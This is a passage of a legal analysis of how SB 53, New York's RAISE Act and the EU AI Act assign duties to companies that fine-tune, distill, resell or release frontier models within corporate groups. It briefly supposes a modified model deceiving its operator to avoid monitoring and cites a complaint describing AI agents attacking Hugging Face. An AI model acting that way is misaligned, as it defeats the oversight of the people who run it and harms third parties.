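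The Commission could adopt part of the Williams test without amending the Act. The criterion in its guidelines is already whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, and compute is only the indicator of such a change. The Commission could add the deliberate removal of safeguards as a second indicator, at least for models that already have systemic risk, and keep the one-third compute threshold for everyone else.

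## Whether fine-tuning makes a company a frontier developer in California and New York

Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, or any other separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Whether such a company is a frontier developer depends on two clauses that are hard to reconcile.

Under section 22757.11(i)(2) in AGORA's copy of SB 53, a model's compute includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The developer definition in subdivision (h) also requires the company itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same two provisions in sections 1420(9)(b)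 and 1420(8).

The clauses are easy to apply together when a lab improves a model it trained itself, because all the compute is its own. The laws are unclear about whether a company that modifies another company's model has to count the compute from the original training run.

### The cumulative and own-compute readings

On the cumulative reading, a company that modifies a model counts the original training run as if it had done that training itself. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" in subdivision (i), which include the counting rule. That rule also refers to "a preceding foundation model", without requiring the developer to have made it. A reader of *More on SB 53* argued this in a comment, asking why somebody who fine-tunes a model wouldn't have to include the original training run.

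On the own-compute reading, only computing power used by the company modifying the model counts. One article took this view before SB 53 passed. It stressed that the person "(not someone else)" must have used the compute, and concluded that a large company could avoid the upper tier by licensing and customizing a model. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. The firm's list of excluded companies doesn't expressly mention those that retrain such models, but it advises companies to compare their own training with the threshold.

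The own-compute reading fits the text better because it gives each clause a separate function. The counting rule determines which models the law covers, and the words about the person determine who is responsible for them. On the cumulative reading, anyone who has trained a frontier model has automatically used enough compute, so the separate compute requirement for developers adds nothing once training is finished. This argument isn't conclusive, because the words "intends to use" mean the requirement would still matter for unfinished runs.

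California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally gives the cumulative reading some support. But the legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the cumulative reading would burden many of them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as covering "cumulative compute", but it is describing the model, so its summary fits either reading.

The two readings give the same result if the company modifying the model itself uses more than 10^26 operations. It probably can't avoid crossing that threshold by training in stages, because the counting rule covers "any subsequent" training. Four further rounds of 3 × 10^25 operations on the same model, for example, would total 1.2 × 10^26.

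### A small fine-tune and a large modification

Suppose the hospital-software maker uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. On the chips in the earlier examples, the fine-tuning would cost about $8,300. Suppose also that a coding company spends about $25 million to add 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 8 × 10^25 to train.

| | Hospital model | Coding model |
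|---|---|---|
| **Original training** | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| **Modifier's own compute** | 10^22 | 3 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | Just over 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| **Frontier developer, cumulative reading** | Original lab and hospital-software maker | Coding company |
| **Frontier developer, own-compute reading** | Original lab only | Nobody |

Under the cumulative reading, the hospital model's software maker would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report, even though it used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount of compute. If it belonged to a group with more than $500 million in revenue, it would also need a full safety framework. Even a customer that fine-tuned the model through a lab's API might count as a frontier developer, if paying for the training counts as using the compute.

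Under the own-compute reading, the coding model is above the threshold but, strangely, has no frontier developer. The original lab's model used too little compute, and the coding company used only 30% of the threshold. In the EU, the coding company would normally be the provider, because it used 37.5% as much compute as the original training. In New York, the two companies might count as one developer if they had planned the whole project together, but not if the coding company simply downloaded the weights.

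### Airbnb, Cursor and undisclosed compute

*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl 2025, in Lawfare) argues that California has to choose between covering too many companies and too few. If the compute used to train an original model counts toward the total of a company that fine-tunes it, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model for customer service. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, the legal-AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could build on open-weight models and avoid the law.

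Curl thinks the statute "seems to say yes" to counting the original model's compute. But Curl quotes the statute as covering "pre-training, fine-tuning", which isn't the enacted wording, and doesn't discuss the requirement that the person itself has used enough compute. If only a company's own compute counts, Airbnb is not a frontier developer unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

Even on the cumulative reading, the Airbnb example depends on facts that Curl doesn't establish. Qwen's original training and Airbnb's additions would together have to exceed 10^26 operations. The result would also have to be a foundation model, which under the statute must be "designed for generality of output". Airbnb could argue that it designed its version only to answer customers' questions, though that argument is weaker if the model can still do everything Qwen could.

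The statute's wording gives more support to Curl's concern about application companies. On the own-compute reading, a company can sell a model at or near the frontier without any developer duties, as long as its own training stays below the threshold. The original lab still has duties for the base model if that model is above the threshold, but if it is below, as in the coding example, there may be no frontier developer.

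Cursor is a less convincing example because its models may be too small for either state law. If the 85% figure for Cursor's share of Composer 2.5's compute is right, the Kimi base must have taken more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the total to exceed 10^26. That is five times the earlier estimate for Kimi K2, although the later K2.5 must have taken somewhat more than K2. The dispute over the two readings also matters little for a company that does most of the training itself. With an 85% share, the readings give different answers only for totals between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26, because above that Cursor's own compute exceeds 10^26.

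Curl also points out that Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so modifiers and regulators may not know whether a modified version is above the threshold. The EU has a fallback figure for such cases, but the state laws don't. The problem mostly disappears on the own-compute reading, because a company knows how much compute it has used.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones while using 60% less training compute. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the draft of the report that Governor Newsom commissioned, lists distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds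 obsolete.

The teacher's training compute probably doesn't count toward the student's total in either state. The counting rule includes the compute used for changes a developer makes to a preceding model, and training a new student doesn't change the teacher. If a lab trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^25, the student would not be a frontier model, however capable it is. If the student started from the weights of a third model, that model's compute could count, but the teacher's still wouldn't.

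The statutes don't address whether the computing power that the teacher model uses to write training examples counts toward the computing power used to train the student model. A developer could call it data preparation, while a regulator could argue that it is part of the student's training.

New York's drafting history supports leaving out the teacher's compute. The State Senate's June 2025 bill expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. On the chips in the earlier examples, $5 million buys about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold. The legislature then removed the clause, so it is hard to argue that the final law still covers distilled models.

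That clause would have left its own gaps. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers, and only students that were smaller than their teachers and had similar capabilities. It also required the teacher to meet the ordinary compute and cost tests, so it would not have covered a student of a distilled model.

Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and releasing only a small student model. The bypass would be partial, because training the teacher makes the lab a frontier developer. If the lab is large, it also needs a framework covering the teacher and has to summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But the lab could release the student without a transparency report, and the duty to report incidents would not cover the student. If an unrelated company trained the student on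 outputs bought through an API, that company would have no frontier-developer duties for the student.

### SB 1047's line and newer proposals

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, did treat a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The company that fine-tuned it would then have been a developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill's June version. A version with less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable precautions against critical harm from derivatives as well as from its own model. Pistillo and Villalobos note that under the final bill, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model.

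This rule would have handled the hospital model sensibly, because it would not have applied to the software maker and would have kept the original lab responsible for certain precautions. But it would probably not have covered the coding model, because the fine-tuning rule applied only if the base was already a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos point out this gap with the example of a base model trained with 10^25 operations.

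Under one proposal, fine-tuning would count toward a model's total compute only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. The figure is derived from the Chinchilla experiments, which measured how language models improve with more compute. Test loss, a measure of prediction errors, varied by about 1% between otherwise similar models, so an improvement of about 2% would be statistically significant. Loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2% improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which the proposal rounds up to 15%.

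Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about models, not about which company is responsible for them, and their main American example was a federal executive order that President Trump has since revoked. But a state could adapt their idea by requiring a company that modifies a model to count the original training compute only if its own training uses more than 15% of that amount. This would fix the problem in both examples, because the hospital-software maker, at 0.005%, would not be a frontier developer and the coding company, at 37.5%, would be.

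The 15% threshold still measures general improvement in performance, not danger. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some techniques drastically improve a model's performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A modifier would also still need to know or estimate how much compute the original developer used.

For distillation, they suggest multiplying a student's compute by up to ten. A student trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations could then count as 1.5 × 10^26, and nobody would need to know the teacher's compute. Ten is high, since a 60% saving at equal performance corresponds to a factor of only 2.5. They also caution that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure such savings. Curl suggests counting the teacher's compute instead, but this would be hard to trace if the teacher's developer hadn't disclosed it.

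For modified models, Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google, Microsoft and the coding company but exclude Airbnb. A bank with a growing AI division might not know whether it was covered.

A spending threshold would be more precise. The July 2026 text of the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies California's cumulative counting rule but omits the words about how much compute the person "has used, or intends to use", which makes it easier to treat a company that modifies a model as a frontier developer. But the bill's stricter tier, for large developers, requires at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue, both including affiliates. A company that did only a little fine-tuning would therefore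 stay out of that tier. Sponsors have since revised the bill, which Congress has not passed.

### What the original developer owes when a stranger modifies its model

Both state laws require a transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". *More on SB 53* objects that the text doesn't specify who must have made the modification. If a stranger downloads a lab's open-weight model and changes it, the lab may not know about the change or be able to find out who made it. The article proposed a sentence exempting the original developer, but the final law has no such sentence.

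The objection is weak because the duty to report depends on the lab "deploying" the modified version. The lab has to publish the report before or when it makes that version available to a third party. If a stranger makes and releases the version, the lab hasn't deployed it, and the better reading is that it owes no new report. The answer could change if the lab offered the stranger's version on its own platform.

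The duty to publish a transparency report covers a substantially modified version of "an existing" frontier model, not only of the developer's own. A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models therefore seems to owe a report if it substantially modifies a competitor's frontier model and releases the result, even on the own-compute reading. On that reading, a company that has never trained a frontier model could release the same version without a report.

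Neither law defines "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so they largely set their own standard. Smaller frontier developers have no such framework.

**Incident reports** are a harder problem because the reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models and doesn't exclude modified copies. In the hospital example, the original lab did nearly all the training, so it would struggle to argue that the fine-tuned model was no longer one of its own. The answer would be less clear for a more heavily modified model.

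Only some incidents involving a modified copy would be reportable. If the copy contributes to a mass-casualty attack, the original lab may have to report it, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks to which the lab's own deployment materially contributes. If the copy deceives the hospital-software maker to avoid monitoring, that alone wouldn't be reportable, because the deception must be against the frontier developer, and on the own-compute reading the hospital-software maker isn't one.

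When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, her approval memo described how the agreed amendments would handle reports of incidents involving a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. Such a report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge", according to the memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. The memo refers to a report, "if any", so it doesn't settle when the original developer has to file one.

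The enacted amendments don't include that sentence, and section 1422, which covers reporting, doesn't mention modifications by third parties. The omission probably makes little practical difference to what a developer can report, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer can explain in the description what it doesn't know, and can amend the report later.

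The original developer also has some protection because the deadlines don't start until it knows of the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe one has occurred. Neither law expressly requires a lab to track down every modified copy of its model.

Section 1427(3) of New York's law preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If a victim sued a lab, the lab could therefore blame a company that removed the safeguards from its model. The section doesn't make that company a frontier developer or excuse the lab from filing a required report.

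The June 2025 bill gave original developers more protection, through a test that the final law dropped. Harm caused by another person's intervention counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both states now use the broader standard of whether the developer materially contributed. A lab that releases open weights therefore has good reason to consider how others might modify them, especially since both laws define deployment to include making a model available for modification.

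### California's review of the definitions

California's Department of Technology could recommend a clearer rule for modifiers in its first review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, although Curl says it "can update" the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Amendments replaced that power with the department's review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

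Some of the review's criteria favor the own-compute reading. The California Department of Technology has to consider whether companies can determine their status before training begins and whether the test is simple to apply. A company can plan its own compute in advance, but it may never learn how much was used to train another developer's model. Outsiders would find either total hard to verify.

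But the department also has to consider whether "frontier developer" covers companies that are "themselves at the frontier". A rule that counts only a company's own compute would exclude one that modified a nearly frontier model into a frontier one, as in the coding example. The 15% rule adapted from Pistillo and Villalobos would cover that company, but it would require information about the base model. If Congress adopts a federal definition, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

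As of August 2026, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California's register of agency reports showed no filing for the first review. On 18 November, the Governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). No published recommendations on the definitions had surfaced by early December.

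A change to California's law would not automatically change New York's, which has its own copy of the definitions. New York's AI office could clarify by rulemaking how to count a modifier's compute, without waiting for the legislature. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes any amendments it recommends.

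## Models trained by one company in a group and released by another

Suppose LabCo trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its sister company, ProductCo, sells the model to the public as a chatbot. ParentCo owns both and has $10 billion in revenue. Under the California and New York laws, LabCo is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and a large frontier developer because ParentCo's revenue counts toward its own. ProductCo almost certainly isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model.

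This arrangement mainly complicates the transparency report requirement, which applies to a frontier developer only when it deploys a model. Both AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text define "deploy" as giving "a third party" access to a frontier model to use, change, copy or combine with other software, but neither defines "third party".

If ProductCo counts as a third party, LabCo deploys the model when it hands the model over to ProductCo, and has to publish its report by then. If ProductCo doesn't count as a third party, LabCo may never deploy the model, and so may never have to publish a report. ProductCo wouldn't have to publish one either, even though it would be selling the model to the public, because the requirement applies only to frontier developers.

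### Whether a sister company is a "third party"

On the separate-company reading, any legal person other than LabCo is a third party. This is the normal starting point in company law. Both statutes also define "affiliate" for the revenue test, so the drafters could have used that word to exclude sister companies from "third party", but didn't.

On the outsider reading, a third party is someone outside the group. The best support for this reading is how the statutes use the phrase elsewhere, since courts usually presume that a phrase has one meaning throughout a statute. A large developer's framework has to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency report has to summarize how far "third-party evaluators" were involved. If a sister company counted as a third party, LabCo could have ProductCo test the model and describe the result as a third-party evaluation.

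The separate-company reading would also make developers disclose some private uses. Suppose LabCo lets ProductCo's engineers write code with a model the group hasn't released. LabCo would be deploying the model and would have to publish a report that includes its release date. Both states otherwise let developers report on internal use in confidence. The definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the frontier model, so it would exclude ProductCo's testing before a launch but not everyday coding.

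LabCo may owe a report on either reading, because the definition doesn't require direct supply and LabCo can make the model available to the public through ProductCo. If LabCo runs the model on its own servers and ProductCo's chatbot sends it each user's question, LabCo is plainly making the model available to those users. The argument is weaker if ProductCo runs its own copy, but still good if LabCo supplied that copy for public sale.

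That is probably the best interpretation of both laws for a planned launch. LabCo would owe its report by the day ProductCo starts selling, and the group's private uses would stay private. A gap would remain if ProductCo received the model for its own use and later decided, without LabCo, to sell it.

Courts must construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes," which supports this interpretation. One stated purpose is greater transparency, and a group could easily defeat that purpose if moving its sales team into another company removed the duty to report. A lawyer for LabCo could answer that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. But light duties can still apply to every group that sells a frontier model.

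Liberal construction doesn't clearly favor the separate-company reading, since the legislature chose confidentiality for internal use. It also can't make ProductCo a frontier developer, because the definition requires training and ProductCo did none.

New York's act has no such instruction, but it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If LabCo and ProductCo counted as one person, that person would have trained the model and sold it to outsiders, so it would owe a report. This argument is less convincing than it would be for two companies that train a model together, because LabCo and ProductCo cooperate only on the release.

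New York's new AI office could settle the question by rule. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking authority under the RAISE Act as broad, and section 1429 lets the office consider additional publication requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final act aligns some key definitions with California's. A New York rule on "third party" could slightly reduce that alignment.

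**If ProductCo changes the model**, the gap is wider. Suppose LabCo publishes a report for the original launch, and ProductCo then fine-tunes its copy and releases a substantially modified version every few months. LabCo must publish a report for each version if ProductCo does this on LabCo's behalf, or if LabCo itself supplies the versions to the public. If ProductCo acts on its own and uses little compute, LabCo hasn't deployed the new versions, and ProductCo isn't a developer on the own-compute reading, so neither would have to publish a report.

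### What each company owes

Most of the other duties don't depend on deployment, so they bind LabCo even on the reading that favors it most.

| Duty | LabCo | ProductCo |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Yes, even before any release | No |
| **Transparency report** | Probably, by the public launch | No |
| **Internal-use summaries** | Yes, possibly including ProductCo's own use | No |
| **Incident reports** | Yes, whichever company sells the model | No, but it can report voluntarily |
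| **Truthful statements about risk** | Yes, for its own statements | Only under other laws |
| **Whistleblower protection (California)** | Yes | Mostly under the state's general law |

**The framework** has to cover LabCo's frontier models, and LabCo has to comply with it. This can make LabCo answerable for what ProductCo does. If LabCo promises in the framework that filters will block questions about biological weapons, and ProductCo runs the filters, ProductCo can put LabCo in breach by switching them off. The framework also has to address the security of unreleased weights. If customers can only chat with the model, its weights are still unreleased, so LabCo should explain in the framework how the group protects the copy on ProductCo's servers. LabCo therefore needs a contract that lets it check what ProductCo is doing, or a parent company that will make ProductCo cooperate.

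Like the term "third party", internal-use summaries raise the question of whether a sister company is an outsider. Both laws refer to "internal use" of the developer's models without specifying whether that means inside the company or inside the group. LabCo's summaries should include any assessment of the risks from ProductCo's engineers using the model if ProductCo is an insider, but can leave that use out if ProductCo is an outsider. LabCo would like to treat ProductCo as an insider for the transparency report and an outsider for the summaries, but a court is unlikely to accept both.

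**Incident reports** cover incidents "pertaining to" LabCo's frontier models, whether or not LabCo deployed them. The deadlines in both states depend on what the developer itself knows, so reports may be delayed if ProductCo, which has the customers and the logs, learns of an incident first. Even a single lab can learn of an incident late. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI recounts the company's claim that it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A group could shorten the delay by requiring ProductCo to tell LabCo about anything serious within hours. ProductCo can also report directly to either state, because both must accept reports from the public.

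**The rule on truthful statements** applies to what a frontier developer says. If ProductCo's advertising falsely claims that the chatbot can't help anyone build a weapon, LabCo hasn't made the statement unless it supplied or approved the wording. ProductCo could still face a claim under California's unfair-competition law, which doesn't depend on who trained a model. The attorney general used that law in a complaint accusing OpenAI of misleading the public.

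**Whistleblower protection** is the duty most likely to cover ProductCo's staff. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents safety staff from making protected disclosures, and it doesn't specify whose employees they must be. LabCo could therefore be in breach if a confidentiality agreement between the two companies prevented ProductCo's safety team from making such disclosures. However, the rules on notices refer to workplaces that the developer maintains, which suggests the drafters were thinking of the developer's own staff.

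If ProductCo fires one of its own safety staff for speaking up, SB 53's new protections probably don't apply, because ProductCo isn't a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. So a ProductCo engineer could safely report that LabCo had broken its framework, but would have less protection for reporting a serious danger that didn't involve a violation of the law.

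### New York's disclosure statement

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. LabCo therefore has to file a statement if it trains or runs the model in New York.

Suppose instead that LabCo trained the model in Texas, and ProductCo runs its own copy and sells access to New Yorkers. The act applies to the model because it operates in New York. But the ban applies to what the large developer does, and ProductCo is the one operating the model. LabCo has to file a statement only if it deploys the model in the state, which again depends on whether it supplies the public through ProductCo. If it doesn't, the ban doesn't seem to require anyone to file.

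The penalty clause could then matter to ProductCo, because its wording covers "any person". The codified section, New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, keeps that wording from the bill. But the clause is probably meant only for large frontier developers, because its other parts apply only to them. Those parts penalize false information in a person's own statement and failure to pay an assessment that only large developers owe.

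ProductCo still has more reason to worry than most companies that run someone else's model, because its whole business may be operating one in New York. At $1,000 a day, a year without a statement would cost $365,000. But the clause doesn't specify who must have filed the statement, so even on a broad reading ProductCo should be safe while LabCo's statement is current. ProductCo can check this on the list of developers that have filed, which the office has to publish. In the Texas example, the office might well try the broad reading, because it would be the most direct way to make the group register.

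The statement may not identify ProductCo. LabCo has to give its addresses, its main owners and every name under which it does business, so ParentCo will appear. But ProductCo is a sister company that owns no part of LabCo, and it may use a different name. A New Yorker who wanted to know which developer was behind ProductCo's chatbot might search the register for ProductCo and find nothing. The office decides what the form must include, so it could fix this by asking developers to list the affiliates that sell or operate the model.

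### Which company in the group is the EU provider

Any of the three companies could be the provider in the EU, depending mostly on the contracts between them. LabCo is the provider if it develops the model for itself and licenses it to ProductCo, or if ProductCo is only LabCo's sales agent. ProductCo is the provider under the European Commission's guidelines if it pays LabCo to develop the model for it and then launches the model. ParentCo would be the provider if it commissioned and released the model.

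Companies in the same group often already have contracts for the work they do for each other, because tax rules generally expect them to deal on market terms. In a common arrangement, a research subsidiary receives its costs plus a margin, and another company in the group gets the results. Such a contract would be good evidence that the subsidiary developed the model on the other company's behalf, although it was probably written for tax reasons.

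A shared brand does little to identify the provider. The definition requires the provider to market the model under "its own name or trademark", but a group's trademarks often belong to the parent or to a company that only holds intellectual property. If "own" meant registered ownership, LabCo and ProductCo might both fail the test, while the trademark owner had neither developed nor released the model. It makes more sense to ask which company presents the model as its own, including under a licensed brand. If several do, the provider has to be identified by who developed the model and for whom.

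**Supplying a model to another company in the same group** can probably count as placing it on the market. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, placing a product on the market requires an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a finished product. Sister companies are separate legal persons, so a licence from LabCo in California to an Irish ProductCo can meet this requirement. The guidelines also refer to an "upstream actor" and a "downstream actor" without excluding related companies.

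If LabCo grants that licence in May for a European launch in September, it probably places the model on the market in May, so it should appoint its EU representative and prepare its training summary before then. A transfer that only lets Irish engineers test the model before release is different, because such testing looks like the research and development that the Act excludes.

If LabCo instead hands the model to a ProductCo in California, the model reaches the EU market with the chatbot. LabCo is still the provider, unless it has clearly excluded the EU. That exception protects a lab from the decisions of an unrelated customer, but ParentCo could use it to choose which of its companies counts as the provider. It could have LabCo exclude the EU in the licence and then have ProductCo launch there anyway. The Commission could reasonably object that an exclusion isn't "unequivocal" if the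 same parent approved both the clause and the launch.

The guidelines' rule on internal use essential to a product for third parties covers some of the cases that the state laws miss. If LabCo never released a model but used it to screen every message to ProductCo's European chatbot, the chatbot's users would be third parties whether or not ProductCo was one. However, the legal basis for the rule is shaky, as it is for other internal uses.

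Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Meta Platforms, Inc. for everyone else. If the American company trained the model for its own business, it is probably the provider, even though European users contract with the Irish company. The Irish company would be the provider only if it had commissioned the model's development. OpenAI's European terms of use also name an Irish subsidiary as the company users contract with, but that doesn't establish who provides the underlying model.

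When a sister company modifies a model, who counts as the provider also depends on whom the work is for. If ProductCo fine-tunes a model for LabCo, the result is still LabCo's model, however much compute ProductCo uses. If ProductCo fine-tunes it for itself, ProductCo becomes the provider once its compute passes the one-third threshold. Sister companies that take instructions from the same parent may find it hard to prove which of them the work was for, so they should record this beforehand.

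### The names on published frameworks

Companies' published frameworks give some idea of how they handle these questions. An early version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) was last updated on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. It stated that it complied with the law, but identified its publisher only as "xAI". The current version (xAI, 2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, names a legal person, xAI LLC. This is an improvement because the duty to publish and follow a framework belongs to a particular company.

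The June framework covers "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok". Because it defines its scope by model, it should apply to Grok even when another company in the group offers it, for example on the social network X. But xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and "xAI's" models might not include those of its newer sister companies. Cursor joined the group in August, after the framework took effect, and is training a large model with SpaceXAI. If xAI LLC does the training and Cursor sells the result, their roles match those of LabCo and ProductCo, and the framework should cover the model. If Cursor does enough of the training to be a developer itself, it needs a framework that applies to its own models.

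The company names also don't quite match across documents. The lawsuit by four advocacy groups names two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies, while the framework's introduction names xAI LLC. This may only be a change of name, but a regulator would have to check before suing anyone for breaching the framework.

*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, attributes Google's framework to Google DeepMind. Google formed that lab in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a British company it had bought, with its own Google Brain team, so the lab's name isn't enough to tell whether Google LLC, a British subsidiary or both trained a particular Gemini model. ConductAtlas reports that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before any model can be broadly deployed. If that is accurate, the rule should cover Gemini in Search, in Google's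 cloud service and on phones, because the model would need approval before its wide release in any of them.

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 under the company's own name. Its AI lab appears to be a division rather than a separate legal entity. If Meta Platforms, Inc. both trains a model and releases it in the United States, the "third party" problem does not arise, because two divisions of one company are the same legal person. Meta doesn't deploy the model by handing it to its product division, but clearly does so by offering it to the public. Two groups whose teams do the same work can therefore have different duties only because one of them incorporated its lab.

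A group framework can also leave a technical gap, because both states require the large frontier developer to publish the framework on "its internet website" and to comply with it. If ParentCo, which has no duty to publish a framework, publishes one for the whole group, LabCo may not have met its own duty to publish. LabCo should therefore formally adopt the group framework and link to it from its own site, and the document should list the companies it binds.

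### Selling a finished model

Suppose LabCo sells the model, with all rights and every copy of the weights, to an unrelated company, BuyerCo. In California and New York the sale is a deployment, since BuyerCo is a third party on any reading, so LabCo must publish a transparency report by the time it hands over the model. BuyerCo can then release the model without a report because it didn't train it. But if BuyerCo is already a frontier developer because of its other models, it must also publish a report, since the duty applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model" and the text doesn't limit this to models the developer trained.

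LabCo remains a frontier developer after the sale because it still "has trained" a frontier model. It is less clear whether the model is still one of "its" frontier models for incident reports and the framework. If "its" refers to ownership, those duties end with the sale, and a buyer with no frontier model of its own doesn't take them over. If "its" refers to origin, LabCo has to report serious incidents that it discovers, even though it can no longer inspect the model or switch it off. SB 53's liberal construction favors the origin reading, since a company could otherwise end public reporting by selling the model. But LabCo can hardly follow a framework for weights it no longer has, so a court might keep the reporting duty and drop most of the other duties.

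New York's June 2025 bill avoided the problem by treating a buyer of all the rights as the developer. The final act dropped that rule but still requires a new disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also lists this requirement. The seller may have no other reason to file, and the buyer may not be a large frontier developer. The requirement works better within a group. If LabCo moves the model's intellectual property to a holding company for tax reasons and keeps running the model in New York, it has to renew its statement, even though nothing has changed for users.

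A model sold partway through training may end up with no frontier developer. Suppose LabCo plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stops halfway and sells the partly trained model to BuyerCo, which completes the run. Each company has used 6 × 10^25 operations. LabCo was a frontier developer while it intended to finish the run, but it no longer is one unless it has another frontier model. BuyerCo is a frontier developer only on the cumulative reading, which counts LabCo's compute as well as its own. On the own-compute reading, the finished model has no frontier developer, unless New York treats the two companies as acting in concert.

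If LabCo launches a model in the EU and then sells it to BuyerCo, LabCo remains the provider because it placed the model on the market. BuyerCo normally becomes a provider only if its own later changes cross the one-third threshold. Until then, LabCo may have to keep documentation up to date, and perhaps assess systemic risks, for a model that BuyerCo controls. The guidelines don't address such sales. The sale contract should therefore give LabCo the right to get information about the model and test it.

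### Selling the company that trained it

If ParentCo sells its shares in LabCo, LabCo remains the frontier developer in California and New York, because it is still the legal person that trained the model. If it was the EU provider, it remains that too. Its new affiliates' revenue may change its size tier. In New York, the change of owners should count as a material change that requires a new disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list those who held at least 5% in the previous five years, so ParentCo may still be listed after the sale.

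The sale also changes ProductCo's position. Suppose LabCo had treated ProductCo as an insider and never published a transparency report. Once ParentCo sells LabCo and keeps ProductCo, LabCo and ProductCo are unrelated, so ProductCo is a third party even on the outsider reading. If LabCo keeps supplying the model to ProductCo, it is now deploying it. LabCo could argue that the model is no longer "new", but under its own reading of the law, it would be making the model available to a third party for the first time. A careful buyer would ask for the missing report before closing the purchase.

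If LabCo merges into the buyer, the effect is much the same as that of a share sale. Under ordinary American merger law, the surviving company takes over the other's obligations and liabilities, so the buyer would have difficulty arguing that the developer no longer exists. An asset sale is riskier for regulators, because the buyer generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to or a court finds that it is really continuing the same business.

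In some AI deals, a company hires most of a lab's staff and licenses its models without buying the lab. Microsoft did this with the AI lab Inflection in 2024, reportedly paying it about $650 million, mainly for the license. If a lab made that kind of deal today after training a frontier model, it would still be the frontier developer under California and New York law, even with few of its researchers left. The company that hired them would become a frontier developer only when it started training a frontier model of its own.

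## How far parents and sister companies answer for a developer

A developer's breach can affect a parent or sister company that owes none of the developer's duties. The parent's turnover may raise the maximum fine, New York makes some developers disclose their owners, and in rare cases a court may order the parent to pay. These rules use different tests from the affiliate rule, which only helps decide whether a developer is large.

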